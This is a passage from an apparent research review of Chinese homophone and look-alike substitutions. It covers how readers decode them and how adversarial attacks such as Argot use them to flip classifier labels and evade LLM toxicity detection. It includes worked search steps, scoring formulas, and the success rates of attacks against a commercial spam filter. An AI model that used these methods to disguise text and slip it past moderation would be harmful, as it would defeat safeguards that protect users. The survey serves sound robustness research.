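The examples in the Beijing and Tianjin papers are perfect homophones, so they provide no direct evidence on how readers cope with a changed tone, a swap of c and ch, or pinyin in place of a character. A reader's accent should affect how easily they recover the original character from a near-homophone. Someone who pronounces ch as c may recover 差 (chà) from 擦 (cā, "wipe") more easily than a Beijing speaker. But accent should make little difference to whether readers notice the error, since 擦 looks just as wrong in the sentence however they pronounce it.

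Readers who know a slang spelling can understand it without sounding it out. A regular user of Chinese social media notices the substitution in 砖家, the mocking spelling of "specialist", but probably reads it about as quickly as an ordinary word. Someone who has never seen it must work it out from sound and context, and may recover "specialist" but miss the mockery. Argot's volunteers were about 24 years old and Wang and Li's were students, so both groups probably knew more internet slang than the average reader. Their ratings may overstate how readable the altered text is for older people.

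### Whether typing habits explain it

The usual explanation for why people can still read the altered text is that pinyin typing errors have accustomed them to wrong homophones. Liu, Zhang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both point to how common these errors are, but neither group measured how often readers see them or whether readers who see more of them read the altered text more easily.

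Liu, Zhang and colleagues explain the readability of look-alikes in the same way. They argue that many people use Wubi, an input method based on the shapes of characters, and have become familiar with characters that look similar. But they also say that pinyin is the dominant method. If familiarity with typing errors were the main influence, most readers should cope better with homophones than with look-alikes. The raters in the study by Liu and colleagues mostly fit this prediction, but the Beijing and Tianjin readers do not.

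Homophones also help English readers, who don't type in pinyin, which suggests that recovering words from their sound does not depend on pinyin typing. But English speakers also see many homophone errors, such as "their" for "there". The nine-year-olds in Beijing also benefited from homophones, and they had presumably typed much less than the students. Zhou and colleagues suggest that children rely on sound because they are used to reading aloud and because schools in mainland China teach pinyin from the start. They cite a 2004 comparison by Cheung and Chen in which students from Guangzhou, who had learned pinyin, did better on tests of awareness of speech sounds than students from Hong Kong, who had not. Learning pinyin at school could therefore help readers recover the original words from homophones even if typing errors had no effect.

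Experience typing in pinyin may still help readers recover the intended words. To test this, researchers could compare people who type in pinyin with people of the same age and schooling who use Wubi or write characters on a touchscreen. Each group would read altered sentences without seeing the originals and write down the intended words. If typing experience helps, the pinyin users should do better than the others with homophones but not with look-alikes. They should also recover 差 from 查 (chá) nearly as well as from 岔 (chà), because typing without tones produces both errors.

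## Attacks on text classifiers in controlled experiments

Many substitutions leave a classifier's answer unchanged, so an attacker has to look for the ones that change it. Researchers have automated this search and measured how often it succeeds, mostly on classifiers that sort reviews into positive and negative or news stories into topics. The target models were small neural networks designed in the mid-2010s, or BERT and its close relatives. The attacks' success rates are therefore a poor guide to how vulnerable current large language models are, but the experiments still show how the search works and which parts of an attack matter most.

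### How Argot searches

Zhang and colleagues describe Argot's black-box search in these steps:

1. Split the text into words with jieba, a free segmentation program.
2. Delete each word in turn, send the shortened text to the target model, and note how far the confidence in the original label falls.
3. Rank the words by that fall and select the most important ones.
4. Alter each selected word in several ways, sending every altered text to the model. Stop as soon as one of them gets a wrong label.
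5. If none does, keep the altered text that lowered the confidence most, and repeat step 4 from there.

Let Score(x, y) be the model's confidence that text x has label y. For an altered text x', Argot calculates

L = Score(x, y) − Score(x', y)

and keeps the text with the highest L. If the attacker wants a particular wrong label s, the formula becomes

L = Score(x', s) − Score(x, s).

With two labels whose confidences add up to 1, both formulas give the same number. With more labels, the second goal is harder because s has to score higher than every other label, not just y.

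Suppose that the target model labels the hotel review 房间干净，但是服务很差 ("the room is clean, but the service is poor") as negative with a confidence of 0.92. The confidences in this example are invented.

| Deleted word | Meaning | Confidence in "negative" | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 差 | poor | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| 服务 | service | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| 但是 | but | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| 很 | very | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| 房间 | room | 0.91 | 0.01 |
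| 干净 | clean | 0.96 | −0.04 |

Deleting 干净 raises the confidence because it was the only praise in the review. Suppose that Argot selects the top two words, 差 and 服务, and tries five changes:

| Change | Kind | Confidence in "negative" | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 差 → 岔 (chà, "fork") | Perfect homophone | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| 差 → 羞 (xiū, "shy") | Look-alike | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| 差 → 糟 (zāo, "awful") | Synonym | 0.90 | 0.02 |
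| 服务 → 服雾 (fúwù, no meaning) | Perfect homophone | 0.84 | 0.08 |
| 服务 → 务服 (no meaning) | Reordered characters | 0.87 | 0.05 |

The model still labels every version "negative", so Argot keeps the one with 岔 and starts a second round from it. Changing 服务 to 服雾 as well lowers the model's confidence in "negative" to 0.47, which flips the label to "positive" and ends the search. The final text, 房间干净，但是服雾很岔, differs from the original in two of its ten characters but sounds exactly the same when read aloud.

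The ranking took only seven queries, one for the full review and one for each deletion. Trying every combination of substitutes is infeasible for longer texts, because a text with n words and S substitutes for each has (S + 1)ⁿ − 1 altered versions. For 20 words with five substitutes each, that is about 3.7 quadrillion versions.

However, the ranking can miss important words when several support the same label. If a review complains about both poor service and a terrible breakfast, deleting either "poor" or "terrible" may hardly lower the classifier's confidence, because the other complaint is enough for a negative label. Both words then rank low, although changing them together would change the label.

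### Argot's results and the share due to sound

Zhang and colleagues trained four sentiment classifiers on four-fifths of a set of 31,659 reviews of hotels, books and electronic products, and kept the rest for testing. Two classifiers were convolutional networks (CNNs), which detect short sequences that indicate sentiment. The other two were LSTMs, which process a text in order and keep a running summary of it. One classifier of each type took characters as input, and the other took whole words.

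| Target model | Accuracy on original reviews | Attack success rate | Characters changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, characters | 89% | 93.73% | 14% |
| CNN, words | 90% | 98.31% | 9% |
| LSTM, characters | 90% | 99.73% | 13% |
| LSTM, words | 90% | 99.05% | 9% |

Zhang and colleagues don't mention excluding the reviews that a model had misclassified before the attack, about a tenth of the total. Even if all of these counted as successes, excluding them would lower the lowest success rate only from 93.73% to about 93%.

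The word-based models misclassified texts after fewer changes. In the longer version of the Argot paper, Liu, Zhang and colleagues suspect that this is because an altered character often produces a word that was not in the model's training data, such as 服雾, whereas a character-based model can still use 服.

Argot mixes homophones with four other kinds of change, so none of these totals measures homophones alone. Similar-sounding words made up the largest share of the changes. To see how well each kind worked on its own, Liu, Zhang and colleagues also tested them separately. Against the character-based CNN, similar-sounding substitutions alone succeeded 70.1% of the time and look-alikes alone 80.1%, compared with 93.73% for all five kinds together.

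Sound-based substitution was therefore the most common type but not the most effective against this model. Liu, Zhang and colleagues attribute its frequency to the large number of possible substitutes. The 70.1% figure also includes near-homophones, so an attack limited to perfect homophones would presumably succeed less often.

The same researchers built a white-box version, which ranks words without deleting them. It calculates how steeply the confidence in y changes as each word's vector changes, and puts the words with the steepest slope first:

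S(xᵢ) = √[(∂f/∂xᵢ₁)² + … + (∂f/∂xᵢd)²],

where f is the confidence in y and xᵢ₁ to xᵢd are the d numbers in the vector of word i. For the character-based CNN this raised the success rate from 93.73% to 99.73% and cut the changes from 14% to 10% of characters. For the word-based CNN it did slightly worse than deletion, with 97.88% success and 13% of characters changed. The slope describes the effect of a tiny movement of the vector, whereas a substitution moves it a long way, which may be why full access to the model helped so little.

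The success of attacks aimed at a particular label, and the number of changes they required, depended heavily on the label. Zhang and colleagues trained CNNs to sort news stories, about 1,000 characters long on average, into five topics. Argot made the word-based CNN label every current-affairs story as "society" by changing about 1% of the characters. It made the character-based CNN label education stories as sports 84% of the time, but had to change 37% of the characters. Current affairs and society share much of their vocabulary, so fewer changes are needed to switch the label.

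BERT and similar models were harder to fool. Liu, Zhang and colleagues attacked five of them, each about 95% accurate on the original reviews. The attacks succeeded 77% to 81% of the time, with far more changes to each text.

### Homophones against other substitutes

Before Argot, Wenqi Wang and colleagues published WordHanding (2019), an attack on Chinese classifiers that used only homophones. Cao, Dawa and colleagues describe it in *Pay Attention to the Robustness of Chinese Minority Language Models!* (2024) as a black-box attack on whole words with its own formula for ranking their importance. They also list CWordAttacker, a 2020 attack that ranks words by the effect of deleting them and replaces them with pinyin or with traditional characters, the older forms still used in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

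Testing whether homophones do more damage than other substitutes requires keeping the target model and the search the same and varying only the substitutes. Liu and colleagues, who adapted English attacks to Chinese, came close to this design. Their search ranks words by importance, which it measures by replacing each word with an "unknown word" marker. It then goes down the ranking once, replacing each word with the most damaging substitute until the label changes. It skips words such as "but" and "I" and never changes the same word twice.

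Liu and colleagues attacked a BERT model that labels shopping reviews and a RoBERTa model that labels news items. RoBERTa is a variant of BERT that is trained differently. Both models classified about 90% of the original texts correctly, and each attack used 500 texts. They call the news task "entailment", which normally means judging whether one sentence follows from another. But its labels are seven news topics, so the results concern topic classification.

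The table gives success rates with and without the researchers' similarity filter.

| Kind of substitute | Reviews, no filter | Reviews, filter | News, no filter | News, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homophone | 74.14% | 49.57% | 86.21% | 86.21% |
| Look-alike | 43.21% | 31.02% | 60.23% | 59.81% |
| Word suggested by a language model | 53.67% | 48.03% | 75.40% | 75.79% |
| Word with a related meaning | 81.20% | 56.49% | 74.94% | 75.00% |
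| All four combined | 96.00% | 87.50% | 98.16% | 98.02% |

Homophones were more effective than look-alikes throughout the Argot experiments, whereas Liu, Zhang and colleagues found the opposite for the character-based CNN. Argot uses an image-comparison network to find the most similar character, while Liu and colleagues chose their look-alikes more loosely. The target models also differ, so we can't tell from these two results which kind of substitution is generally more effective.

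On news, homophones were the most successful single method by about ten points. On reviews, words with a related meaning did better, but some of those successes are doubtful because human raters found that these texts matched their original label least well. With the filter on, homophones (49.57%) and a language model's suggestions (48.03%) were nearly equal. About 450 reviews remain after the misjudged ones are removed, so each figure has a margin of error of nearly five points either way.

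The filter made a large difference for reviews and almost none for news. The news result is odd because the homophone attack altered half of a news text on average, so a strict filter should have rejected many of the altered texts. The model behind the filter may be insensitive to this kind of change in news, or the filter may not have been working properly there. Either way, the high success rates on news don't show that the altered texts kept their meaning.

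The examples show several ways in which a homophone can change the answer. In a review complaining that a phone was prone to 死机 (sǐjī, "crashing"), the attack wrote 四机 (sìjī, "four machine"). This removed the evidence for a complaint, and BERT's answer went from 95% negative to 84% positive. In a short item about the New Year, the attack added evidence for a wrong answer by changing 应该 (yīnggāi, "should") to 赢该, whose first character (yíng) means "win". The topic went from culture to sports, though a small change was enough because the model had been only 52% confident in "culture".

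A third example is less convincing. In a news item about an Olympic champion's visit to Macau, the attack replaced 澳 (ào), short for Macau, with 熬 (áo, "endure"). This changed RoBERTa's label from Hong Kong and Macau politics to sports. A reader who saw only the altered text, about a champion bidding farewell to residents, might well label it sports too.

Polyphonic characters can also inflate the success rate. Liu and colleagues report that their program sometimes looked up the wrong pronunciation but still recorded a success if the label changed. They describe these cases as rare but give no count.

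In *Character-level Adversarial Samples Generation Approach for Chinese Text Classification*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) described an attack that replaces only polyphonic characters, which their program labels using a purpose-built dictionary. They aimed to change less of the text than earlier attacks with homophones or traditional characters. Polyphonic characters are common, so the attack has a fair number of possible targets, but it cannot replace a character that has only one reading, even if the classification depends on it.

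### Combining sound and shape

A substitute that both sounds and looks like the original character should be harder to notice than one that does only one of these. In *Adaptive Immune-based Sound-Shape Code Substitution for Adversarial Chinese Text Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) search for such substitutes with an 11-place code. Part of the code represents a character's sound (initial, final and tone), and the rest represents its shape (layout, corner strokes and stroke count).

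For example, 骛 (wù, "speed along") has the code 5J04218127C and 鹜 (wù, "duck") has 5J04218127E. The codes differ only in the last place, which represents the number of strokes (12 for 骛 and 14 for 鹜). A program can find the most similar characters by comparing the sound and shape parts of their codes.

Wang and colleagues also replaced the fixed word ranking. Their objection is that the importance of a word changes once others have changed, so a ranking made at the start goes out of date. Their search, which borrows its terms from the immune system, works with 40 altered versions of the text at once. It scores each version x' as

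1 − P(y | x') − 0.5ρ(x'),

where P(y | x') is the model's confidence in the correct label and ρ(x') is the share of the 40 versions that differ from x' by three words or fewer. The last term penalises versions that resemble many others, so that the search doesn't concentrate on one idea too early.

In each round, the program makes several copies of each version in the better half, changes another word in most of the copies, and keeps the best copy of each version. It replaces some words in the weaker half with words from the best version found so far. The search ends when the target model misclassifies a version or after 30 rounds.

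Wang and colleagues tested this on 24 combinations of data set and target model, with 500 texts per data set. The target models were a CNN, an LSTM, BERT and three related models. They also ran Argot and the attack by Liu and colleagues on the same models, which makes the comparison fairer than one between results from different papers. The right-hand columns below show results for hotel reviews from the travel site Ctrip, averaging 139 characters, with BERT as the target.

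| Attack | Success, average | Characters changed, average | Success, hotel reviews | Characters changed, hotel reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 97.27% | 12.29% | 97.04% | 7.04% |
| Liu and colleagues | 95.01% | 17.93% | 97.04% | 9.93% |
| Argot | 94.68% | 14.88% | 96.83% | 9.62% |

The success rates are so close that the number of changes is more informative. Three attacks carried over from English, which used words with related meanings or a language model's suggestions, averaged only 69% to 90% success and changed 19% to 27% of the characters.

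The advantage over Argot may come more from the new search than from the sound-shape code. When Wang and colleagues kept their substitutes but went back to ranking by deletion, they fooled BERT on 88% of news texts and changed 22% of the characters. On the same texts, Argot fooled BERT 89% of the time and changed 19% of the characters, while the full method fooled it 94% of the time and changed 14%.

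The search sent BERT an average of 7,334 queries for a news text of about 116 characters. A service that limits how often a user can submit text would stop most such searches. Argot's deletion step needs only one query per word plus one for the original text, but the later rounds add more.

How vulnerable a classifier looks on short texts depends on whether changes are measured as a percentage or a number of characters. Fooling BERT took changes to 7% of the characters in a hotel review and 27% in a review from the shopping site JD.com, but JD.com reviews average only 43 characters, so both percentages come to roughly ten or eleven characters. The percentage may be higher for product reviews simply because they contain fewer characters besides the ones that determine the label.

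Wang and colleagues also included a true entailment task, in which the model had to decide how a second sentence relates to a first. The attack could change only the first sentence. Against BERT, it succeeded 98% of the time by altering 8% of the characters, or about two characters in a text of 24. In such a short text, a single wrong character may change what follows from the sentence, so some of the answers counted as wrong could be defensible.

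An attack's success rate also depends on the set-up. Liu, Zhang and colleagues had reported that Argot fooled BERT on 81% of reviews and changed 37% of the characters. When Wang and colleagues reran Argot in their own version, it fooled BERT on 90% to 97% of reviews and changed 10% to 27% of the characters. The reviews, BERT's training and the details of Argot's code all differed, so a ten-point gap between attacks in separate papers is not evidence that one is stronger.

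### Substitutes chosen by vector

Wang and Li ignored pronunciation and let the target model's own vectors choose the substitutes. Their white-box attack, AdvChar, adds a small vector eᵢ to the vector of each character, then replaces the character with whichever one now lies closest. If eᵢ is small enough, the closest character is still the original and nothing changes. The program adjusts all these additions together, in up to 100 steps, to make the following sum as small as possible:

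‖e‖ + c · g(x').

The first term is the overall size of the additions, and c sets how much the second term counts. That term measures how far the correct label y still leads:

g(x') = max[f(x')_y − (highest score of any other label), −κ],

where f(x')_y is the model's score for y. Once another label leads by κ, there is nothing further to gain, and the program can concentrate on making the additions smaller.

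On news titles in 14 topics, BERT's accuracy fell from 91.8% to 0%, with an average of 1.6 characters changed. On descriptions of WeChat financial accounts, it fell from 88.6% to 0%. The attacks depended on choosing the right substitutions, because random changes rarely fooled the model. When Wang and Li replaced two random characters in each news title with characters whose vectors were quite different, they succeeded only 4% of the time. In the account descriptions, three random changes succeeded 0.6% of the time.

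Wang and Li suspect that the model relied on a few telltale characters and gave too little weight to the rest of the title. In one crime story, AdvChar replaced 女 (nǚ, "female") with 庾 (yǔ, a surname), and the model reclassified the story as entertainment. In the training data, that surname belonged to a celebrity and appeared only in entertainment news.

AdvChar could choose among thousands of characters at each position, whereas a homophone attack usually has only a handful. It also had access to the model's parameters, and many of its texts were short titles. These figures therefore don't show that choosing substitutes by vector works better than choosing them by sound.

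### Texts that fool a second model

An attacker who can't query the target model often enough can attack a substitute and hope that the altered texts also fool the target. This worked fairly well between similar models. When Wang and Li tried their altered texts on other BERT classifiers, accuracy dropped to 57% on the news titles and 55% on the account descriptions. When they aimed for a particular wrong label, accuracy on the descriptions dropped from 88% to 14%. These targeted attacks changed more than twice as many characters as the untargeted ones, which probably made them less dependent on the specific model they were designed to fool.

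Wang and colleagues' altered texts transferred less well to a second model. They altered reviews until DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, gave the wrong label, which worked 98.7% of the time. The same texts lowered BERT's accuracy only from 95.5% to 80.0%, so BERT misclassified roughly one in six of the reviews it had previously classified correctly. Texts made with Argot lowered its accuracy to 86.3%. These searches stop as soon as the first model's label changes, often by a narrow margin, so a second model that weights the words slightly differently may still classify the text correctly.

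Liu, Zhang and colleagues used Argot to alter 300 spam text messages, then submitted them to a commercial content filter run by the Chinese internet company Baidu. They had not queried the filter during the search for alterations. About 30% of the messages got through. They don't report how many of the original messages the filter would have missed, so the effect of the alterations could be smaller.

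Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) combine sound, shape and meaning in the attack they describe in *Multimodal adversarial example generation method for Chinese text classification*. They decide which words to change first using the target model's confidence and how widely a separate language model's predictions vary when the word is hidden. They treat words that the context leaves open as sensitive positions.

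These searches would need some changes to work on a current chat model. Argot's L depends on a confidence score for each label, but a service built on a chat model may return only the label. The attacker would then see no difference between deleting 很 and deleting 差 unless one deletion changed the label, and would have little basis for ranking the words. The attacker could still use texts prepared on another model, but the only test of a commercial system described here used a filter from 2022 or earlier.

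## Large language models tested on rule-made substitutions

In most tests of large language models, a program uses a fixed rule to replace some characters in every text with homophones, rather than searching for substitutions that fool the model. Researchers then compare the model's answers before and after. The texts are usually offensive posts from Chinese social media, since people who write such posts often use homophones to get past filters. Substitution usually lowers the model's scores, but the drop ranges from about one percentage point to more than fifty. Much of that variation seems to come from which characters the rule changes and how researchers measure the result.

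### How ToxiCloakCN pairs its posts

Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *ToxiCloakCN*, built their test from ToxiCN, a collection of labelled posts from the Chinese sites Zhihu and Tieba. They chose 2,293 offensive posts, each containing at least one word from ToxiCN's list of swearwords, and 2,289 inoffensive ones, preferring those that also contained such a word. A program then used a homophone dictionary to replace about 30% of the characters in each of these 4,582 posts. Xiao and colleagues found that higher rates made posts hard to understand and lower rates changed too little.

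In one example, a rule turns 河南人 (Hénán rén, "people from Henan") into 贺楠仁 (hè nán rén). The tone of the first syllable changes, so the rule produces homophones that match only when tone is ignored, as well as perfect ones. According to *Lost in Pronunciation* (2025), such rules can create only fairly simple and predictable substitutes.

Each altered post has the same label, topic and length as its original, so if a model does worse on the altered posts, the substitutions must be the cause. Comparing plain posts with a separate set full of homophones could not establish this, because people who use homophones may also write about other topics or phrase their insults less directly, and either could make their posts harder to classify. This method assumes that the original label still fits the altered post. Xiao and colleagues carried the labels over but report no test of how many altered posts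 readers understood.

If substitution turns b right answers into wrong ones and c wrong answers into right ones, accuracy on n posts changes by (c − b)/n. The number c matters because the program also altered inoffensive posts. A model that wrongly flags a harmless joke because of a swearword may stop flagging it once a homophone hides the word. The number of newly missed insults can therefore be larger than the net drop in correct answers.

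Applying a fixed rule gives every model the same altered posts, which makes the models easy to compare. But the rule produces only one rewriting of each post, whereas an attacker keeps trying until one works. If each random rewriting has an independent 10% chance of fooling a model, an attacker who tries 20 has a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, chance of succeeding at least once.

Huang and Chen (2024), in *Chain Association-based Attacking and Shielding Natural Language Processing Systems*, describe a search of this kind. Their program replaces words through chains of associations. For example, it can replace 幼稚 (yòuzhì, "naive") with 拿衣服 (ná yīfu, "take clothes"), which sounds a little like the English word "naive". It looks for the altered text x' with the highest value of

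(1 − C(x')) / L(x'),

where C is the target model's confidence in the correct label and L is the total number of steps in the chains. ToxiCloakCN's rule makes no use of C, so it cannot aim at the words that a particular model relies on.

### What happened to the scores

Xiao and colleagues report macro-F1. For each label, let h be the number of posts that correctly receive it, a the number that wrongly receive it, and m the number that should receive it but don't. Then

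F1 = 2h / (2h + a + m),

and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "offensive" and "inoffensive". A perfect model scores 1, and tossing a coin scores about 0.5 on balanced data.

The scores below are from the June 2024 preprint, not the version published at a conference later that year. The large language models received a Chinese prompt and the text of the post, without the added pinyin discussed later as a defence. Xiao and colleagues had trained the three open models further on COLD, another collection of Chinese offensive posts, but used GPT-4o without further training. COLDetector is an older classifier based on BERT.

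| Model | Original posts | Altered posts | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.796 | 0.727 | 0.069 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 0.700 | 0.669 | 0.031 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.689 | 0.666 | 0.023 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.691 | 0.669 | 0.022 |
| COLDetector | 0.625 | 0.582 | 0.043 |

All five models are now outdated. GPT-4o's score fell the most, but it still scored higher on altered posts than the others did on the originals. A weak model's score has less room to fall because the model already misses many posts, but that explains only part of the difference. GPT-4o lost 23% of its margin above 0.5, the score expected from random guessing, while the three open models lost 12% to 16%. With English prompts, the four large models' scores fell by 0.038 to 0.055.

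The scores on unaltered posts were already modest. If GPT-4o's errors were split about evenly between the two labels, its score of 0.796 means roughly 930 wrong answers, and substitution added a net 320 or so. The choice of posts probably lowered the scores, because many of the inoffensive ones contain swearwords. The open models had also learned from COLD, whose annotators may have judged offensiveness by a different standard.

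Xiao and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to how large language models predict the next word, since homophones break up the familiar sequences that the predictions depend on. They did not test this, and their results give a reason to doubt it. COLDetector is built on BERT, which learns by filling in hidden words using the text on both sides, yet it lost more than the three open models did with Chinese prompts. A simpler explanation is that the substitutions remove evidence, as in the hotel complaint. Researchers could test the two explanations separately by replacing only unimportant words with homophones, which would disrupt the sequence but keep the evidence.

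A model can label a post correctly while misunderstanding it. GPT-4o and a human annotator both called one altered post offensive, but GPT-4o took 家爆 (jiābào) to mean domestic violence, whereas the annotator understood that the writer had reported and mocked someone.

### An impossible score for the keyword list

Xiao and colleagues also tested a keyword list, which flags a post if it contains any word from ToxiCN's list of swearwords. They report that its macro-F1 fell from 0.300 to 0.003. The second figure is far too low to be explained by the list's failure to match words alone.

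Such a list would label every post inoffensive. The F1 score for "offensive" would be zero, and for "inoffensive" it would be

2 × 2,289 / (2 × 2,289 + 2,293) = 0.666,

which makes a macro-F1 of 0.333. To score 0.003, the list would have to miss nearly all the offensive posts and also flag nearly all the inoffensive ones.

The macro-F1 of 0.300 for the original posts is also impossible if the same word list was used for selection and detection. Every offensive post was in the sample because it contained a word from the list, so the list should flag all 2,293. Even if it also flagged every inoffensive post, its macro-F1 would be 0.333, and each inoffensive post it didn't flag would raise the score.

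The 0.003 may be the share of offensive posts that the list still caught, about seven posts, but then the corresponding share for the originals would be 100%, not 30%. The row may mix two measures or two lists, or contain an error. An exact-match list misses a word whose characters have changed, but these two numbers don't show how often that happened.

### Substitutions aimed at the offensive words

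Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, applied their rules only to the offensive words in each post. GPT-4o-mini marked these words in 2,533 offensive posts from ToxiCN, and did so correctly 98.6% of the time according to human checkers. A program then altered the marked words in eight ways, producing a separate version of the post for each and changing 28% of its characters on average.

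Three of the eight methods use sound. The first replaces words with homophones, such as 外挂列早 (wài guà liè zǎo, no meaning) for 歪瓜裂枣 (wāi guā liè zǎo, literally "crooked melons and cracked dates", a jibe about looks). The match ignores tone, which differs in the first two syllables. The second writes out the pinyin in full. The third keeps only the first letter of each syllable, which is much more ambiguous. For example, "sr" can stand for 生日 (shēngrì, "birthday") or 杀人 (shārén, "kill someone").

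The table gives the detection rate, meaning the percentage of offensive posts that a model labelled as such, with a Chinese prompt.

| Model | Unaltered | Homophones | Full pinyin | First letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 91.8 | 48.6 | 80.7 | 57.1 |
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 49.0 | 88.6 | 55.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.5 | 44.2 | 75.8 | 50.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 72.5 | 45.9 | 60.0 | 47.9 |
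| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.1 | 39.0 | 74.5 | 41.7 |
| GLM-4-Air | 89.5 | 53.2 | 86.6 | 54.6 |
| Qwen-turbo | 90.6 | 68.1 | 94.0 | 79.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.9 | 53.5 | 72.7 | 53.1 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 90.6 | 60.7 | 82.1 | 69.2 |
| Average | 86.2 | 51.3 | 79.4 | 56.5 |

Homophones lowered the average detection rate by 35 points, while full pinyin lowered it by seven. Four human annotators rated the readability of posts with homophones 4.2 out of 5 on average and that of posts with full pinyin 4.4, so readability can hardly explain this gap. The result fits Yue and colleagues' finding that models connect words that sound alike through pinyin. When the pinyin is already in the text, the model can skip the first step of working out the substitute's pronunciation.

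GPT-4o and Qwen-turbo did slightly better with full pinyin than with the original characters. Yang and colleagues suggest that some changes make models more sensitive to harmful content. The models may also treat a word in Latin letters as a sign that the writer is hiding something. Yang and colleagues altered no inoffensive posts, so their results cannot show whether the models understood the posts better or were just more likely to flag altered text.

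o3-mini, the one OpenAI model in the test designed to reason before answering, lost 43 points to homophones. Models from Chinese companies had no clear advantage over American ones. DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest detection rate for homophones and Qwen-turbo the highest.

### Why the losses differ so much

GPT-4o's macro-F1 fell by seven points in ToxiCloakCN, while its detection rate fell by 32 points in the test by Yang and colleagues. The difference in measures explains part of this gap. A detection rate covers only the offensive posts, whereas macro-F1 also counts the inoffensive ones, on which a model may do as well as before. Yang and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged 2.7% of inoffensive posts. If that rate stayed the same, the model's fall in detection from 85.5% to 44.2% would correspond to a drop in macro-F1 from about 0.91 to 0.69 on balanced data, which is still more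 than three times GPT-4o's loss in ToxiCloakCN.

Which words were changed probably explains much of the rest. ToxiCloakCN's rule can change any word in its dictionary, so it may leave an insult intact while changing "better" or "people from Henan". Yang and colleagues changed the insult every time. Both altered a similar share of the text, so the perturbation rate alone is a poor measure of how severe a test is.

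Prompt wording affects detection nearly as much as the substitutions do. With English prompts, GPT-4o caught 77% of unaltered posts but 21% of those with homophones. Yang and colleagues also tried a shorter and a more detailed Chinese prompt on three models. GPT-4o-mini's detection rate for homophones fell from 44% with the main prompt to 33% with the shorter one and 18% with the detailed one. Qwen-turbo's rates were 68%, 26% and 37%. It did better than GPT-4o-mini with the main and detailed prompts but worse with the shorter one, so a ranking of models based on a single prompt is unreliable.

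The main prompt also instructed models to label a post harmless if its meaning was unclear and it contained no insult. A model that detected a strange string but couldn't decipher it would therefore be following instructions if it labeled the post harmless. Detection was even lower with the shorter prompt, which omitted this instruction, so removing it would not have solved the problem.

Wu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Chinese Offensive Language Detection with Homophonic Perturbation*, found much smaller losses. They took substitutes from the candidates Google's input software offers, so that the errors would resemble those in real typing. The software supports both pinyin and the shape-based Wubi method, so some substitutes may look like the original rather than sound like it. The target models had all trained on unaltered COLD posts.

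| Model | Accuracy, COLD test set | Accuracy, altered posts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 56.3% | 52.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| BERT | 81.5% | 80.7% |
| Chinese RoBERTa | 82.4% | 81.4% |

Accuracy varied by about one point between training runs, and only the drop for Qwen2.5-3B was clearly larger than that. But the test probably understates the effect of homophones. Wu and colleagues discarded altered sentences that a second language model rated too different from the originals, which may have removed the substitutions that confuse language models most. They also compared the altered posts with COLD's general test set instead of with their own originals, so differences between the posts could hide a loss of accuracy.

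### Tests of models from 2026

No published study yet appears to have tested the newest models on matched pairs of posts, one plain and one with rule-made homophones, though two studies from 2026 come close.

In *Harder to Defend*, Kang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four other systems on several collections of offensive posts, including ToxiCN and the altered set by Yang and colleagues, with all eight kinds of change mixed together. GPT-5.4 missed 50% of the ToxiCN posts and 59% of the altered ones. Claude's misses rose from 44% to 50%, while Gemini's fell from 49% to 44%. Commercial moderation services from Tencent and Baidu missed more than 80% of both sets, perhaps partly because they apply their own definitions of what to block.

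The two sets are not matched pairs, so these differences only roughly indicate the effect of the changes. The results also do not show that GPT-5.4 is worse than GPT-4o, which caught 81% of unaltered posts in Yang and colleagues' test, because the prompts and the selection of posts differed.

Kang and colleagues give separate results for posts that express hostility indirectly. GPT, Claude, Gemini and the small open model Qwen3-8B missed an average of 64% of these posts before homophone substitution and 68% after. The models had already missed most of the posts, so homophones could add few further misses. A language model wrote the substitutions, so this was not strictly a test of a fixed rule. Kang and colleagues call the share of missed posts the attack success rate, but it includes posts that a model would have missed without the substitution.

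*SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used matched pairs to test twelve models, including GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its rules change the shape of characters, not their sound. For example, 加 (jiā, "add") becomes its two components, 力口, or the similar-looking Japanese letters カロ. Two annotators who saw the altered forms without context identified the original character 99% of the time.

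The models chose among four labels. Accuracy fell by only 5.0 percentage points, but just 75.7% of the originally correct answers stayed correct. If a model labeled 600 of 1,000 original posts correctly, it would get 146 of those wrong after the substitutions but 96 of the other 400 right, for a net loss of 50. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since a model can switch between labels on a borderline post.

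The models missed more harmful posts (up 6.1 points) and flagged more harmless ones (up 4.7 points). A test that altered only harmful posts would not have shown the second effect.

Wang and colleagues also altered only the words that determined the label in some versions and only the rest of the post in others. For the strictest comparison, they used 157 posts with equal numbers of changeable characters in both parts. Changing the words that determined the label reduced performance more, which supports the explanation that Yang and colleagues found larger losses than ToxiCloakCN did because they always altered the insult.

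## Substitutions that people write themselves

The rules described so far swap characters without regard to what a person would write. People write the wrong character when they mistype, joke, or want to hide a word from a filter or an outsider. Their substitutions differ from rule-made ones in ways that matter for testing. Typing slips often form real words, jokes may use digits or English, and a disguised insult can look like an ordinary sentence.

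### How often people mistype

Research on spelling checkers provides the best measurements. Hu, Meng and Zhou (2022), in *CSCD-NS*, started with over eight million sentences from Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site. A detection model removed the 91.2% that looked correct, and native speakers checked 40,000 of the rest. They found errors in 46% of these, usually one per sentence. A check of 2,000 removed sentences showed that 99.2% had indeed been correct. Together, these figures give a rough estimate of how many sentences contain a spelling error:

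0.912 × 0.008 + 0.088 × 0.46 ≈ 0.048,

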